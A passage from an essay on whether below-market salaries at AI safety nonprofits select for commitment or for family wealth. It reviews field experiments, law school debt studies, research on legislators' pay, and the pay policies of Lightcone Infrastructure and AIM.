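Both wages offered in the Mexican experiment were higher than what the typical applicant had earned before, so it did not test a pay cut. In the towns that offered 3,750 pesos, applicants' previous jobs had paid about 3,480 on average, and in the towns that offered 5,000, they had paid about 4,300. Only 14 percent of all applicants had a job when they applied. The experiment suggests that paying well above people's previous wages doesn't discourage those who want to serve the public. It is much weaker evidence about how people respond to an offer of half what they could earn elsewhere.

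The Uganda study is closer to the case of low pay for important work. Promoters earned about 30,000 shillings a month for around 15 hours a week, while women in the study earned about 175,000 a month from their main work and typically worked 35 hours a week. Promoter work therefore paid roughly two fifths as much per hour. A safety nonprofit that pays $200,000 to someone with a $500,000 company offer is paying a similar proportion. But the promoters could keep their other work, and a researcher who joins a nonprofit usually has to give up the company job.

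Ashraf and colleagues list three conditions for their result to hold elsewhere, and AI safety meets them fairly well. Applicants have to know that the job does some good. Those who select them have to be able to recognize ability, and a safety organization can use trial projects and published research, which are probably better guides than school exams. Finally, ability has to pay off more in other jobs, as it clearly does at AI companies. Ashraf and colleagues expect a stronger effect where private employers reward ability well, whereas in rural Zambia about half of the people qualified to apply had no paid work.

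But a nonprofit job may do more for an AI researcher's career than the health job did for the Zambian workers. By 2019, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for the training that promotion required. A few years at a well-known safety nonprofit might lead to a better job much sooner.

Deserranno also mentions a Danish study by Barfort and colleagues (2015), which found that higher public sector wages would make the pool of candidates for public jobs more dishonest and less motivated. Denmark resembles San Francisco or London more than rural Uganda does, and the Danish result is closer to what defenders of low pay expect. But the study describes a hypothetical change in wages, and it concerns people who want public jobs in general, not specialists whom employers compete to hire.

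The work is also different. Researchers can count household visits and weigh children, but good judgment is hard to measure, which is why safety organizations worry about commitment. The Zambian workers could easily slack off, since they worked alone and supervisors rarely saw them. Those who came for the career still made more visits, which counts against the idea that ambitious people work hard only when someone is watching. But a safety researcher also has to choose which problems to work on and when to report bad news, and none of these experiments measured how pay affects those choices.

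These studies also provide little evidence on whether lower pay favors people with money. Deserranno found that the different leaflets attracted women with similar incomes, but suggested that this may be because incomes in the villages varied little. In Zambia, about 70 percent of applicants were farmers whichever poster they had seen, and the published comparison of applicants doesn't include their wealth. In Mexico, the exam included questions about applicants' past earnings and how important wealth was to them, but not about how much wealth they had.

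## Checking whether lower pay favors people with family money

Critics of low salaries usually claim both that people with family money can more easily take lower-paid, more rewarding work, and that higher salaries would bring in people without it. Research on parents' income and student debt mostly supports the first claim, although some studies found no effect. The second has much less support. The most direct evidence comes from politics, where US states that pay their legislators well have no more working-class legislators than states that pay almost nothing, and possibly fewer.

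### Richer parents and more rewarding jobs

Boar and Lashkari (2021), in *Occupational Choice and the Intergenerational Mobility of Welfare*, asked whether the children of richer parents go into occupations that are more rewarding in ways other than pay. They scored occupations using seven questions from the General Social Survey, a regular survey of US residents. Workers said whether they were treated with respect, kept learning, could develop new abilities and had to work fast, and how much heavy lifting, hand movement and variety their jobs involved. Boar and Lashkari adjusted the answers for income, hours and time in the job, then combined them into one index for 54 occupations. College teachers, archivists and curators have some of the highest scores, and freight handlers and drivers some of the lowest.

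They then matched the index to 4,637 parent-child pairs from a survey that has followed American families since 1968. Among children of similar age with the same years of schooling, those with richer parents worked in higher-scoring occupations. Doubling the parents' income was associated with a score about 0.27 higher on an index that runs from roughly −4 to 4. That is a small difference for any one family, but it appeared among both men and women, in different racial groups and at different levels of education.

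Family money could produce this pattern in two ways. It may let a child take a rewarding job that pays less, which Boar and Lashkari call the affordability channel. Or better schooling or connections may help the child earn more in rewarding occupations, so that choosing one means no loss of pay. A banker's daughter who becomes a museum curator fits the first explanation if her parents help with the rent, and the second if their friends on the museum's board got her a well-paid post.

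To separate the two, Boar and Lashkari built a model in which people care about both money and the quality of their occupation. As in the threshold formula, an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more, so a person with richer parents needs a larger raise to accept a worse job. If the value of money is logarithmic, someone who lives on a $100,000 salary and values a job's quality at 0.1 on that scale would need about $10,500 more a year to give up that quality. If they also received $100,000 a year from their parents, they would need about $21,000 more.

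The estimates fit this account. Boar and Lashkari calculated how much extra pay people would need to move from the 75th percentile of the index to the 25th. For people with typical parents it was about 10 percent of earnings, and for the children of rich parents it was as much as 25 percent. When they assumed in their model that family background raised pay equally in every occupation, the link between parents' resources and job quality fell only from 0.25 to 0.20. When they assumed instead that nobody cared about job quality, it fell to 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

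American society looks less mobile when job quality is counted along with earnings. Boar and Lashkari ranked parents by their resources and children by their earnings, and found that a child whose parents ranked 10 percentiles higher ranked 3.6 percentiles higher on average. The difference grew to 4.1 percentiles when they added the dollar value of each child's job quality to the child's earnings, and to 4.8 when they also counted how well the occupation suited the child's tastes. They describe this as a 15 to 35 percent fall in mobility, using the worst occupation as the baseline for job quality. The fall is 8 to 31 percent if the baseline is an occupation at the 25th percentile of quality.

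However, this index does not measure devotion to a mission, since none of its seven questions is about whether the work helps anyone. It also scores occupations, not employers, so a computer scientist at Anthropic and one at METR would get the same score. Boar and Lashkari provide good evidence that family money lets people be choosier about their work. Some would probably use that freedom to join a nonprofit, but the study did not test this.

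### Inheritances in Denmark

*Intergenerational Mobility in Welfare* (Khorunzhina, Wedewer and Wu, 2025) found a different pattern in Denmark. It compared Danes born in 1980 and 1981 with their parents, both by pay and by the total value of their jobs. It estimated that value from how workers move between jobs. If workers keep leaving one job for another, the second is probably better, in pay or in some other way. The link between the generations was 31 percent weaker for total job value than for pay, so counting job quality made Denmark look more mobile.

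Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies rank parents. Boar and Lashkari rank them by income and wealth, but the 31 percent figure comes from ranking them by how good their own jobs were. When Khorunzhina and colleagues ranked parents by earnings, which is closer to the American method, the parents' rank predicted the total value of a child's job about as well as it predicted the child's pay, so on that comparison job quality does not change the advantage of having high-earning parents.

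Khorunzhina and colleagues tested more directly whether people stay in well-paid jobs because they can't afford to leave. They followed people whose parents died suddenly and left them money, in some cases more than a year's income. If a lack of money had been keeping these people in jobs they disliked, some of them should have moved to more rewarding work. Their careers did not change, even when they inherited young.

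This counts against the affordability explanation, though less than it may seem. Children of wealthy parents may have already been counting on family money when they chose their careers. If so, a sudden death changed only when the money arrived. An inheritance may also be small compared with a permanent pay cut. An engineer who inherits $200,000 after tax and gives up $100,000 a year in pay would use up the inheritance in two years.

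Khorunzhina and colleagues found that family wealth mattered mainly through education. Children from wealthier homes were more likely to get college degrees, which led to jobs with better pay and conditions. The same may be true in AI safety, where much of the sorting by family background could happen before anyone sees a salary offer. Raising the salary for a job that requires a doctorate does not help people who could not afford to get one. But Boar and Lashkari compared people with the same amount of schooling, so differences in years of education do not explain their American result.

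### Law students and debt

Law graduates face a choice much like the AI researcher's, between firms that pay very well and public interest jobs that don't. Researchers have therefore used law schools to study whether debt pushes people toward the higher-paying jobs.

*Educational debt burden and career choice* (Field, 2009) studied a lottery at New York University's law school that assigned admitted students one of two financial aid packages.

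| | Loan package | Tuition package |
|---|---|---|
| During law school | Student borrows to pay tuition | School pays tuition |
| If the graduate works in public interest law | School repays the loan | Graduate owes nothing |
| If the graduate works elsewhere | Graduate repays the loan | Graduate reimburses the school |

The two packages had the same monetary value. With either one, graduates who went into public interest law owed nothing, and those who joined a corporate firm had to pay for their education. But students with the tuition package were 36 to 45 percent more likely than those with loans to take a first job in public interest law. If 30 out of 100 students with loans took such jobs, 41 to 44 out of 100 with the tuition package would.

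Field's result is strong evidence about debt but only indirect evidence about wealth. Both groups could expect the same amount of money from each career, so the threshold formula predicts no difference between them. Field attributes the difference to psychological responses to debt. Some students apparently dislike owing money even when they can expect someone else to repay it. Students whose parents pay for law school don't have to borrow, so family money could still make public interest work easier to choose.

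The University of California, Irvine opened a law school in 2009 and offered free tuition to the class of 2012 to attract students before it was accredited. The class of 2013 paid half the tuition and the class of 2014 paid two thirds. Later classes had no guaranteed discount. In *A Faustian bargain?*, Boutcher, Houle and colleagues (2023) used these differences to study how debt affected careers. They found little or no evidence that it influenced whether graduates started out in government or public interest law, or whether they hoped to be working there five years after graduation.

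The Irvine students who paid less were better off financially, so this comes closer than Field's lottery to testing the effect of money. But it is a weaker experiment because Irvine gave different discounts to different classes, which graduated into different job markets, whereas NYU used a lottery. Boutcher, Raup-Kounovsky and Seron (2018), in *Financing Legal Education Through Student Loans*, also found that the class with free tuition had less debt, but students with partial discounts did not owe significantly less than those with no guarantee. The test of debt's effect on careers therefore depends heavily on a single class at a new school.

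Irvine's students may also have been unusual. Erwin Chemerinsky, then the dean, wrote an article titled "Creating a Law School That Emphasizes Public Interest Law". People who chose Irvine for that emphasis might have gone into public interest work however much they owed. The NYU packages gave every student in the lottery a financial reason to choose public interest law, so a dislike of debt may have had more influence there. Field's finding that debt can matter is more reliable, because a lottery makes the two groups comparable. The Irvine result is a reason to doubt that debt matters everywhere or matters a great deal.

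In the State Bar of California's 2019 *California Law Student Survey*, more than 70 percent of respondents who had given up on public interest work cited debt as a reason. But some may have cited debt because it sounds better than wanting a corporate salary, and the percentage doesn't show how many equally indebted students kept to their plans. Boutcher and colleagues cite research in which law students drifted toward corporate work during their studies, often around the time they chose a job for their second summer. They also cite a survey in which lawyers had an average of about $70,000 of law school debt whether or not they worked in public interest law. If debt alone kept many people out of that work, we might expect the lawyers who do it to owe less.

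In 2011, the economists Jesse Rothstein and Cecilia Rouse studied undergraduates at a wealthy institution that had replaced loans with grants. According to Boutcher and colleagues' summary, students who received grants had less debt and were more likely to take lower-paid public service jobs. Unlike NYU's tuition package, a grant makes a student richer as well as less indebted, so the study is better evidence that money matters. Its results are also consistent with Luo and Mongey's finding that students with more debt took better-paid but less satisfying jobs.

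### Why a large loan can be a sign of money

Debt is a poor measure of how much money someone has. In *The Price of Borrowing for College*, Guo and Zhong (2026) studied what happened when the interest rate on US federal student loans changed. The rate is the same across the country, but students borrow more in regions with many private universities, so a change affects students there more. Guo and Zhong compared graduates who had left high school in different years and regions.

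When the interest rate was one percentage point higher, students in a typical region borrowed about $1,600 less. They relied more on their parents and their own savings, which presumably left their families with less money. Their total interest payments barely changed, because the higher rate applied to smaller loans. A student with a large balance may therefore have borrowed at a low rate and kept their savings, while one with no loan may have spent all of the family's savings.

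Students who faced higher rates went on to earn about 2.2 percent more a year for each percentage point, mostly by working longer hours. They also chose majors and occupations in which pay grows faster, and were slightly less satisfied with their independence and responsibility at work. The affordability explanation predicts this trade for people with less money, but the loss of satisfaction was tiny. About 97 percent of graduates were satisfied with their independence, and a one-point rise in the rate lowered that share by about half a percentage point.

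Guo and Zhong found no difference between graduates whose fathers had a college degree and those whose fathers did not. If family money protects people from this kind of pressure, the children of college graduates should have reacted less. But a father's degree is only a rough guide to his wealth. The study measured earnings and satisfaction, and its main results do not cover whether graduates chose nonprofits.

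### Paying state legislators more

If people without money turn down low-paid jobs because they can't afford to take them, raising pay should attract more of them. American reformers make this argument about state legislators, whose pay varies widely by state. New Hampshire pays most of its legislators $200 for a two-year term, and New Mexico pays only a daily allowance. California, Michigan and New York pay more than $75,000 a year.

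In *Does Paying Politicians More Promote Economic Diversity in Legislatures?*, Carnes and Hansen (2016) compared state legislators' salaries with their occupations in all 50 states in 1979, 1993, 1995 and 2007. They counted people as working class if their main job was manual, clerical, in a service industry or with a union. About 52 percent of Americans fit this description, compared with about 7 percent of legislators in states that paid almost nothing and about 2 percent in states that paid more than $75,000.

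States that pay more also tend to be larger and to have longer legislative sessions, which could make it harder for workers to serve. After adjusting for session length and staff numbers, Carnes and Hansen found that the share of legislators who were working-class was 0.41 percentage points lower for each extra $10,000 of salary. After they adjusted for nine other features of the states, including poverty and union membership, the difference was 0.57 points. By these estimates, the share in a state that pays $75,000 is 3 to 4 points lower than in a state that pays nothing. They found no level of pay above which more workers began to serve.

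Carnes and Hansen looked at changes within states between 1979 and 2012. States that raised pay neither gained nor lost working-class legislators compared with the others, so something else about the high-paying states may explain why they have so few. The evidence that raises did not bring more workers into office is much better than the evidence that they drove workers out.

Career politicians, meaning legislators with no job outside politics, became more common as pay rose. The share of lawyers was about the same at every salary, and business owners, teachers and social workers became less common. Some career politicians could have given up working-class jobs to enter politics, so Carnes and Hansen used a 2012 survey that asked candidates about their previous work. Working-class people were no more likely to run, win or run again in states that paid more. But only 1,907 of about 10,000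 candidates answered, and just 52 of them were working class, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

Carnes and Hansen suggest that higher pay makes office more attractive to affluent professionals, who then compete with workers for seats. Their evidence is indirect and comes from a survey that asked candidates whether they had worried about losing income when they first ran. White-collar candidates worried less in states that paid more, but among working-class candidates the level of worry was similar across states. This fits the idea that a raise matters most to people with well-paid jobs to give up. However, the survey could not include people who considered running but decided against it, and those are the people a low salary would have put off.

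### Occupation and wealth

Legislators can lack other income without being working-class. A retired executive and a young teacher with no savings both count as white-collar, but only the executive can easily live on $200 a term. Carnes and Hansen quote Morgan Cullen, a policy analyst, who said that many legislators in low-paying states were retired or were wealthy business owners. If a raise replaces some of them with full-time politicians who live on their salaries, it brings in people with less money without adding any working-class legislators. Business owners make up a smaller share of legislators in better-paying states, which would fit this explanation, but Carnes and Hansen did not measure legislators' wealth.

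Other studies they review give some support to this view. When American politicians earn more, they are less likely to take a second job while in office, which suggests that low pay makes them rely on other income. Studies of who gets elected have mixed results. One covering six decades found no link between politicians' salaries and their education or how likely they were to be lawyers, but Besley, Ghatak's co-author, found that better-paid governors were more often lawyers. After Finland raised the pay of members of parliament by 35 percent in 2000, education levels rose modestly among female candidates but not among male ones.

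The European Parliament is a cleaner test of a large raise. Some members used to earn up to ten times as much as others, until a new law made their salaries equal. *Does Better Pay Make Better Politicians?* compares changes in behavior and backgrounds among members whose salaries changed by different amounts. Higher pay made members more likely to run for re-election and increased political competition. It had no noticeable effect on how hard they worked or how much legislation they produced.

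Higher pay also led to the election of members who had attended less highly rated colleges. The study treats this as a decline in quality, but it could also mean that the raise helped people from less privileged families, who are less likely to attend elite universities. The study adds to the evidence that a raise can change who gets a job, but it didn't measure family background, so it doesn't show whether the new members had less money.

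### When a raise brings in people with less money

A job can become more affordable for people without money and still go to someone richer. In this example, three researchers are equally committed (m = 0.5 in the threshold formula), and all amounts are after tax. Ana could earn $120,000 elsewhere and has no other income. Ben could earn $300,000 elsewhere and gets $60,000 a year from his family. Carla could also earn $300,000 but has no other income.

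| Nonprofit salary | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| $170,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
| $200,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

At $80,000 only Ana, who has no family money, would take the job. Raising the salary to $170,000 makes the job better for Ana, but it also attracts Ben, who will probably get the job instead of her if his $300,000 offer reflects greater skill. At $200,000 Carla would also take the job, and she can compete with Ben on equal terms.

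A raise attracts people with better outside offers, who may also come from richer families. Whether the staff ends up coming from richer or poorer families depends on how closely outside offers track family background, how many jobs there are, and how the employer chooses among applicants.

Displacement matters less when an employer is short of qualified people. A safety nonprofit that would hire every good senior researcher it could find does not have to reject Ana because Ben has applied. If it can afford to pay them all, raising pay adds people like Carla without displacing anyone. The research on debt and parents' income is then the better guide, and it suggests that higher pay would make the staff somewhat less dependent on family money.

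Junior jobs are closer to the legislators' case. If 300 people apply for four places, a higher salary will attract stronger competition, and an employer who favors graduates of famous universities may hire from richer families than before. Elections are still an imperfect comparison, because a candidate needs voters, donors and usually a party, while a research applicant has to convince only a few people who can look at their work.

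Much of the cost of getting a job can also come before the first paycheck. Carnes and Hansen suggest that losing wages while campaigning may deter workers from running for office more than the salary does. They found more working-class legislators in states with stronger unions, perhaps because unions recruit candidates and support their campaigns. Someone who wants to move into AI safety may similarly have to spend months on unpaid research before an employer will consider them. A person with no savings may be unable to do this, even if the advertised salary is high.

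## What happened at organizations that chose to pay less

Lightcone Infrastructure and AIM both chose to pay below market and have publicly described how it went. Lightcone still aims to pay about 30 percent less than industry, but a shortage of money has pushed its salaries lower. In 2026, AIM decided that its low salaries favored people with savings, family money or a well-paid partner, and it raised its pay. Neither organization ran an experiment or published any measure of its applicants' commitment, so these cases are better evidence of the drawbacks of low pay than of whether it selects for commitment.

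### Lightcone's 30 percent discount

In October 2021, Lightcone Infrastructure advertised for software engineers and generalists in Berkeley at "industry salary minus 30%". It expected salaries to start at $150,000 and was open to paying $315,000 to someone who could make $450,000 in industry.

A fixed low salary shuts out the people with the best offers when AI companies raise their pay, but a percentage discount like Lightcone's doesn't. By the threshold formula, a person with no other income needs a commitment of at least 0.36 to accept a 30 percent pay cut, whether their outside offer is $200,000 or $600,000. Among the 1,000 researchers with outside offers of $300,000, about 670 would accept $210,000. Their average commitment would be 0.66, compared with 0.50 in the whole pool, and 23 percent of them would have other income, compared with 20 percent. In that model, a 30 percent cut selects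 somewhat for commitment, as defenders of low pay hope, and very little for wealth, which is what critics fear.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, has mostly explained why it doesn't pay even less. In a fundraising thread in late 2024, he wrote that his staff could earn a lot elsewhere and that it doesn't make sense for people to sacrifice more than 30 percent of their salary for this kind of work. Lightcone made its pay more competitive in 2022, when it grew beyond its first few employees, because he felt that extremely low salaries no longer made cultural or institutional sense.

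Habryka guessed that his own pay had averaged about $70,000 a year, among the lowest salaries at Lightcone. He took low pay "mostly as a costly signal to employees and donors" that he was serious about the mission. He also gave up his salary for part of 2024, after donating about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. The money came from cryptocurrency that had risen in value, which had little to do with his job. The donation was a real sacrifice, but an equally committed founder without savings could not have sent the same signal.

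### Objections to the discount

Other commenters on the 2021 announcement defended the discount as a filter. One wrote that it keeps out people who only want the money. Another argued that staff who don't care about the mission pursue their own power and start infighting. Someone asked why Lightcone couldn't just fire those people. That is a reasonable alternative if managers can tell who they are, but in safety research they may not find out for years.

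A sharper objection was that the discount also filters out people who believe in the mission but don't want an employer to underpay them on purpose. The critic distinguished a charity that can't afford to pay more from one that wants staff to prove their loyalty, and compared the second to hazing. If candidates agree, the same $200,000 could attract committed people to a poor organization and repel them from a rich one. Deserranno's experiment in Uganda showed that applicants draw conclusions about a job from high pay. They may also draw conclusions about an employer from an advertised discount, but nobody seems to have tested this.

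One commenter defended the discount on grounds of fairness rather than selection. Suppose you want a hedge between your garden and your neighbor's, and the neighbor is a landscaper who charges $100 an hour. The neighbor wants the hedge too, so it seems fair to pay less than the usual rate. Another commenter replied that if the whole street benefits from the hedge, everyone on it should contribute to hiring someone at the market rate, and that person can donate if they wish. AI safety is much more like the second case, since almost everyone who benefits is neither the employer nor the researcher.

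The critic who thought the policy could not scale also worried that it would pay people less the more they share the organization's values, which gives them a reason to hide those values. That is a problem when an employer bargains with each candidate, but Lightcone takes the same percentage off everyone's salary, so a candidate gains nothing by seeming less devoted.

Lightcone's discounted salary would have been a raise for some recruits. A commenter pointed out that Lightcone also competes for staff with other nonprofits, some of which might pay 40 percent less than industry. Someone who moved from one of those to Lightcone would earn about 17 percent more. They would still earn less than in industry, but they had already accepted that when they joined the other nonprofit.

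The requirement to work in Berkeley may have put off more committed people than the lower pay did. One commenter would "happily take a 30% paycut" to work for an organization with the right goals, but couldn't move to the Bay Area. Another described a friend in finance who wanted to work on AI safety but was reluctant to uproot a working partner and leave a house and family. Commenters are not a sample of applicants, but neither objection was about the salary. A location requirement selects for people who have few ties to where they live, or whose partners can easily move.

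### Whether the policy still holds

The rule depends on knowing what each person could earn in industry. A commenter worried that if Lightcone asked candidates for offer letters, some would look at their options and change their minds. Lightcone replied that this would be fine, and that it had encouraged past recruits to take other options seriously even after making them an offer. This is a sensible way to make sure people who accept lower pay do so knowingly.

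According to Habryka, by late 2024 every generalist at Lightcone had previously earned about 1.4 times their current salary, been offered that much, or had an outside evaluator estimate that they could earn it. Most employers have weaker evidence of what their staff could earn elsewhere. However, the benchmark seems to have changed. Habryka described the salary in 2021 as roughly 30 percent less than the best offer a person could get, and in 2024 as 70 percent of a conservative estimate for a similar job. If a programmer's best offer is $450,000 and the conservative estimate is $350,000, the salary is $315,000 under the first benchmark and $245,000 under the second, which is 46 percent below the best offer.

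Lightcone then ran short of money. For six to eight months in 2024 it cut salaries by half on average, which left staff with about a third of what they could earn in industry. Habryka thought this was unsustainable and expected that he would eventually lose staff or encourage them to leave for better-paid jobs. People will temporarily accept a salary that would have stopped them from applying, so we can learn little from those months about who would join at that salary.

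Habryka (2025), in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, said that staff still earned roughly 70 percent of what he was confident they could make in industry, but that Lightcone had not raised salaries for quite a while and was drifting below that level. The 70 percent policy was therefore still the target that December, but actual pay was lower. He also expected Lightcone Infrastructure to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. In 2021 critics had asked why a movement with so much money would underpay anyone. By 2025 Lightcone was paying less because it had to, so its later salaries don't show whether low pay works as a filter.

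Lightcone has also made exceptions for people with lower outside pay. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Hiring*, an undated advertisement for someone to manage its conference venue, offered $120,000 or 30 percent below the candidate's industry salary, whichever was higher. Anyone who would earn less than about $171,000 elsewhere takes a pay cut of less than 30 percent, and someone who would earn $100,000 gets a raise. For jobs like this one, the salary filters out hardly anyone who can do the work.

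### Generosity and good judgment

In *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, Ozden (2022) made a fuller argument that restraint on pay protects an organization's values. Ozden objected to salaries above $150,000, or more than 120 percent of the market rate, becoming normal at effective altruism (EA) organizations, but was not defending poverty wages.

Ozden worried about decisions that nobody checks. A less committed researcher might choose the most interesting questions over the most useful ones, and a less committed operations manager might hire similar people, so the organization's values would weaken a little with each hire. Ozden had seen two such people seriously damage the work of a group of ten. Better interviews would help, but Ozden doubted that recruiters could reliably tell a candidate whose altruism is seven out of ten from one whose altruism is eight.

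Ozden suggested paying up to 80 percent of the market rate, with a lower percentage for people who could earn more. Someone who could earn $200,000 might get 60 percent, or $120,000. Under the threshold formula, a person with no other income needs a commitment of 0.22 to accept 80 percent of their outside offer and 0.51 to accept 60 percent. This scale therefore requires the most commitment from the people with the best offers, which is strange if able researchers are scarce.

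In a reply to the post, Stefan Schubert argued that Ozden had treated willingness to work for less as the same thing as sharing the organization's values. Some people would choose research questions very carefully but wouldn't accept a low salary. Others, especially from the wider nonprofit world, would accept the salary without caring much about which work does the most good. He recommended testing for good judgment directly, for example by checking whether candidates can resist motivated reasoning.

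Schubert cited surveys of the general public, led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, that measured two traits. "Expansive altruism" is willingness to give up resources for others, including distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus" is willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping. Schubert called the correlation between them relatively weak. Another commenter objected that, at about 0.243, it is decently large by the standards of personality psychology.

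Both descriptions are defensible, but an employer needs to know how well altruism predicts a focus on effectiveness. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.243 means that about 58 percent of people in the more altruistic half of the population are also in the more effectiveness-focused half, compared with 50 percent of people picked at random. So an employer who selected perfectly for altruism would do only slightly better than chance at finding people who care about effectiveness.

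The commenter's more serious objection was that the researchers had chosen their survey questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism. Two sets of questions chosen this way may correlate for that reason alone, which would make the reported correlation too high. The questions may also measure the underlying traits poorly, which would make it too low. A similar measure of altruism had a correlation of 0.39 with effectiveness-focus, though the same problem affects the effectiveness questions. Even a correlation of 0.39 would raise the 58 percent only to 63 percent.

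The dispute over the number matters less than it seems to, because neither trait is the same as willingness to take a pay cut, and people who apply to safety nonprofits differ from the general public. Applicants have usually already thought about which problems matter most. If some apply mainly out of generosity and others mainly because they care about effectiveness, the two traits could be unrelated or even negatively related among applicants.

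Ozden largely accepted the distinction and agreed that a lower salary would not select for a focus on effectiveness. Another commenter made what may be the best remaining argument for Ozden's side. As effective altruism becomes better known, applicants can more easily learn to say the right things, so a willingness to take less pay becomes useful as separate evidence. This is true to a point, but that willingness is weaker evidence when a candidate has a trust fund and gives up little by taking less pay.

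### AIM's reversal

AIM, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, helps people start charities that work on problems such as poverty and factory farming. It has described its experience of low pay in unusual detail, though it is not an AI safety organization and doesn't compete with AI company salaries.

Until 2026, all of AIM's staff earned between about £42,000 and £55,000 for full-time work, whatever their seniority. AIM had several reasons for this. Money it didn't spend on salaries could go to effective charities, flat pay prevented arguments over who earned what, and the charities it helped start tended to copy its frugality. It also believed the salaries selected for people motivated by the mission.

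In April 2026 AIM surveyed its staff. The results were uncomfortable:

- 47 percent relied on support from a partner, family or friends to make their finances work.
- 88 percent were saving less for the long term than they would like.
- 35 percent were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary didn't change.

AIM had always adjusted salaries to people's needs in theory, but staff didn't feel comfortable asking for what they needed, and AIM described a subtle culture of shame around the subject. An employee with two children could therefore end up with much the same salary as one with none.

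AIM had also lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a gap of around £5,000 a year. Salary was the most common reason promising people gave for turning AIM down when it approached them. A defender of low pay could say these candidates didn't care enough about the work to give up £5,000, although AIM had already assessed them and wanted them more than anyone else. Or they may have needed the £5,000 because they couldn't cover their rent and childcare on £49,000, the median salary at AIM. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing the candidates' circumstances.

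AIM concluded that low, flat pay selects for people who can "afford to care at these prices", meaning those with savings, low expenses, family money or a better-paid partner. Before introducing new pay rules, it reviewed the policies of ten other organizations, tested a draft on some of its staff and had lawyers check it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time London salary | About £42,000–£55,000 | £40,000–£90,000 |
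| How staff get a higher salary | Raise the subject themselves | Name a figure in a yearly review |
| Support for people training to start a charity | £1,900 a month by default | Usually $2,000–$5,000 a month, more if needed |

Staff now work out a private budget, which AIM never sees, and request a single salary figure with a short explanation. AIM doesn't negotiate or question how people live, and accepts requests that fit the policy and that it can afford. The average salary rose by about £10,000, and requests were well below the £90,000 ceiling. Almost everyone AIM consulted outside the organization had called the policy insane and predicted that all the staff would ask for the maximum.

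AIM rejected the idea that everyone can afford the same financial sacrifice, but it still thinks that people should take less than they could earn elsewhere. The bottom of its new salary range is slightly lower than its lowest old salary.

The raise of £10,000 each for twenty or so staff comes to roughly £200,000 a year, whereas meeting the three candidates' demands would have added about £15,000. But under a flat pay scale AIM could not easily offer a newcomer £5,000 more than colleagues in similar jobs, and the survey suggested that it also risked losing existing staff.

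### What a survey of existing staff cannot show

AIM's survey probably covered very few people. AIM has a little over 20 employees, and the percentages it published, including the 94 percent who supported needs-based pay, are all consistent with 17 respondents. If there were 17, the 47 percent who relied on other people's money were eight people, and one different answer would have changed that figure by about six points.

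The larger problem is that the survey could not reach people who saw the salary and never applied, who declined an offer, or who had already left because they couldn't live on it. AIM acknowledges this and expects future employees to use more of the new range than current staff do. The modest requests are weak evidence that £90,000 is high enough, because they came from people who had already found a way to live on about £49,000.

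The 47 percent is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Many people in London, including many with high salaries, share housing costs with a partner. To show that low pay had selected for outside support, AIM would need to know how common such support was among people who turned down its jobs, or among staff at a similar charity that paid more. Low pay can also produce the same figure without any selection, because people who take a £45,000 job may start relying on a partner who earns more. To distinguish this from selection, AIM would have had to ask people about their finances before they joined.

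The published results also didn't include a measure of commitment. The eight people with outside support may be as committed as the other nine, or more so. The survey gives AIM good reason to think its salaries were causing hardship, but it can't show whether higher salaries will make the staff less committed. The near-unanimous support for needs-based pay is also limited as evidence, because people who wanted pay to reflect seniority or performance had less reason to join AIM.

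Founders in AIM's program for new founders set their own salaries from their grants and mostly chose similar amounts, despite living in very different circumstances. AIM suggests that founders copied one another, that people with higher needs never became founders, or probably both. In one respect, this is stronger evidence than the survey, because salaries based on need should have varied much more in a group that included single parents and recent graduates.

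These findings apply best to safety organizations that pay similar amounts, such as small charities and university groups. A researcher earning $200,000 at a Bay Area nonprofit may have to give up on buying a house, but is much less likely to need help with everyday expenses.

### Refusing a rival's offer

Some researchers stayed at one AI company in 2025 or 2026 despite far larger offers from another. Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (2026) mentions a Meta offer to one researcher worth $250 million over four years. Turning down an offer like that doesn't prove that a researcher puts their mission ahead of money, because staying pays more than an ordinary salary. They may already hold shares that they would lose by leaving.

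Suppose an Anthropic researcher with $50 million of unvested shares turned down a $250 million offer in February 2026. At the valuation then, staying meant giving up $200 million. Anthropic's valuation had risen fivefold by November, so those shares would have been worth up to $250 million, as much as the offer. A colleague who turned down the same offer with $10 million of unvested shares would have ended up with at most $50 million, giving up at least $200 million.

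However, it would be unfair to judge the decision only by what happened later. In December 2025, Habryka put the chance of Anthropic going public in 2026 at only about 35 percent, and assumed a valuation of around $300 billion. A researcher who stayed was taking a risk. To interpret the refusal, we would need to know what that person expected the shares to be worth, because optimism about the company is easy to mistake for devotion to its mission.

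Vested shares also matter, because they count as other income. Suppose staying is worth $20 million over four years and moving is worth $250 million. Under the threshold formula, a researcher with $1 million in savings needs a commitment of about 2.5 to stay, while one with $100 million of vested shares needs 1.1, less than half as much.

Even an altruist might have a financial reason to stay at Anthropic. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one. If the match covered the whole gift, donating $62.5 million of Anthropic shares would send $250 million to charity, as much as giving away the entire Meta package before tax. An employee who planned to do this would be acting out of commitment, but turning down Meta's offer would not reduce the amount they could give.

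The researcher may also be committed to something other than safety. They may like their colleagues, distrust Meta's management or want to work on the best model. None of these reasons would lead them to accept $200,000 from a nonprofit. A director would learn more from people who joined an AI company recently, hold few shares and still turn down offers from its rivals. People who give up unvested shares to work at a safety organization would tell the director even more, though the director would still need to know how much they had already saved.

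## What pay does to the makeup of safety organizations

AI safety researchers are mostly young, male and highly educated. Nobody seems to have published figures on their savings, their parents' incomes or how many of them have children, so it is impossible to say whether low pay has filled the field with people from richer families. A lack of money would get in the way during training, while waiting for a grant, and when someone with a family tries to change careers. Some former AI company staff, by contrast, own shares that have made them rich enough to work for almost anyone.

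### What surveys have measured

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most of the roughly 125 respondents were under 30 and 84 percent were male. About 55 percent were politically progressive, and only four respondents called themselves conservative. Nearly all respondents had answered a post on LessWrong, so researchers who don't read that site are probably underrepresented.

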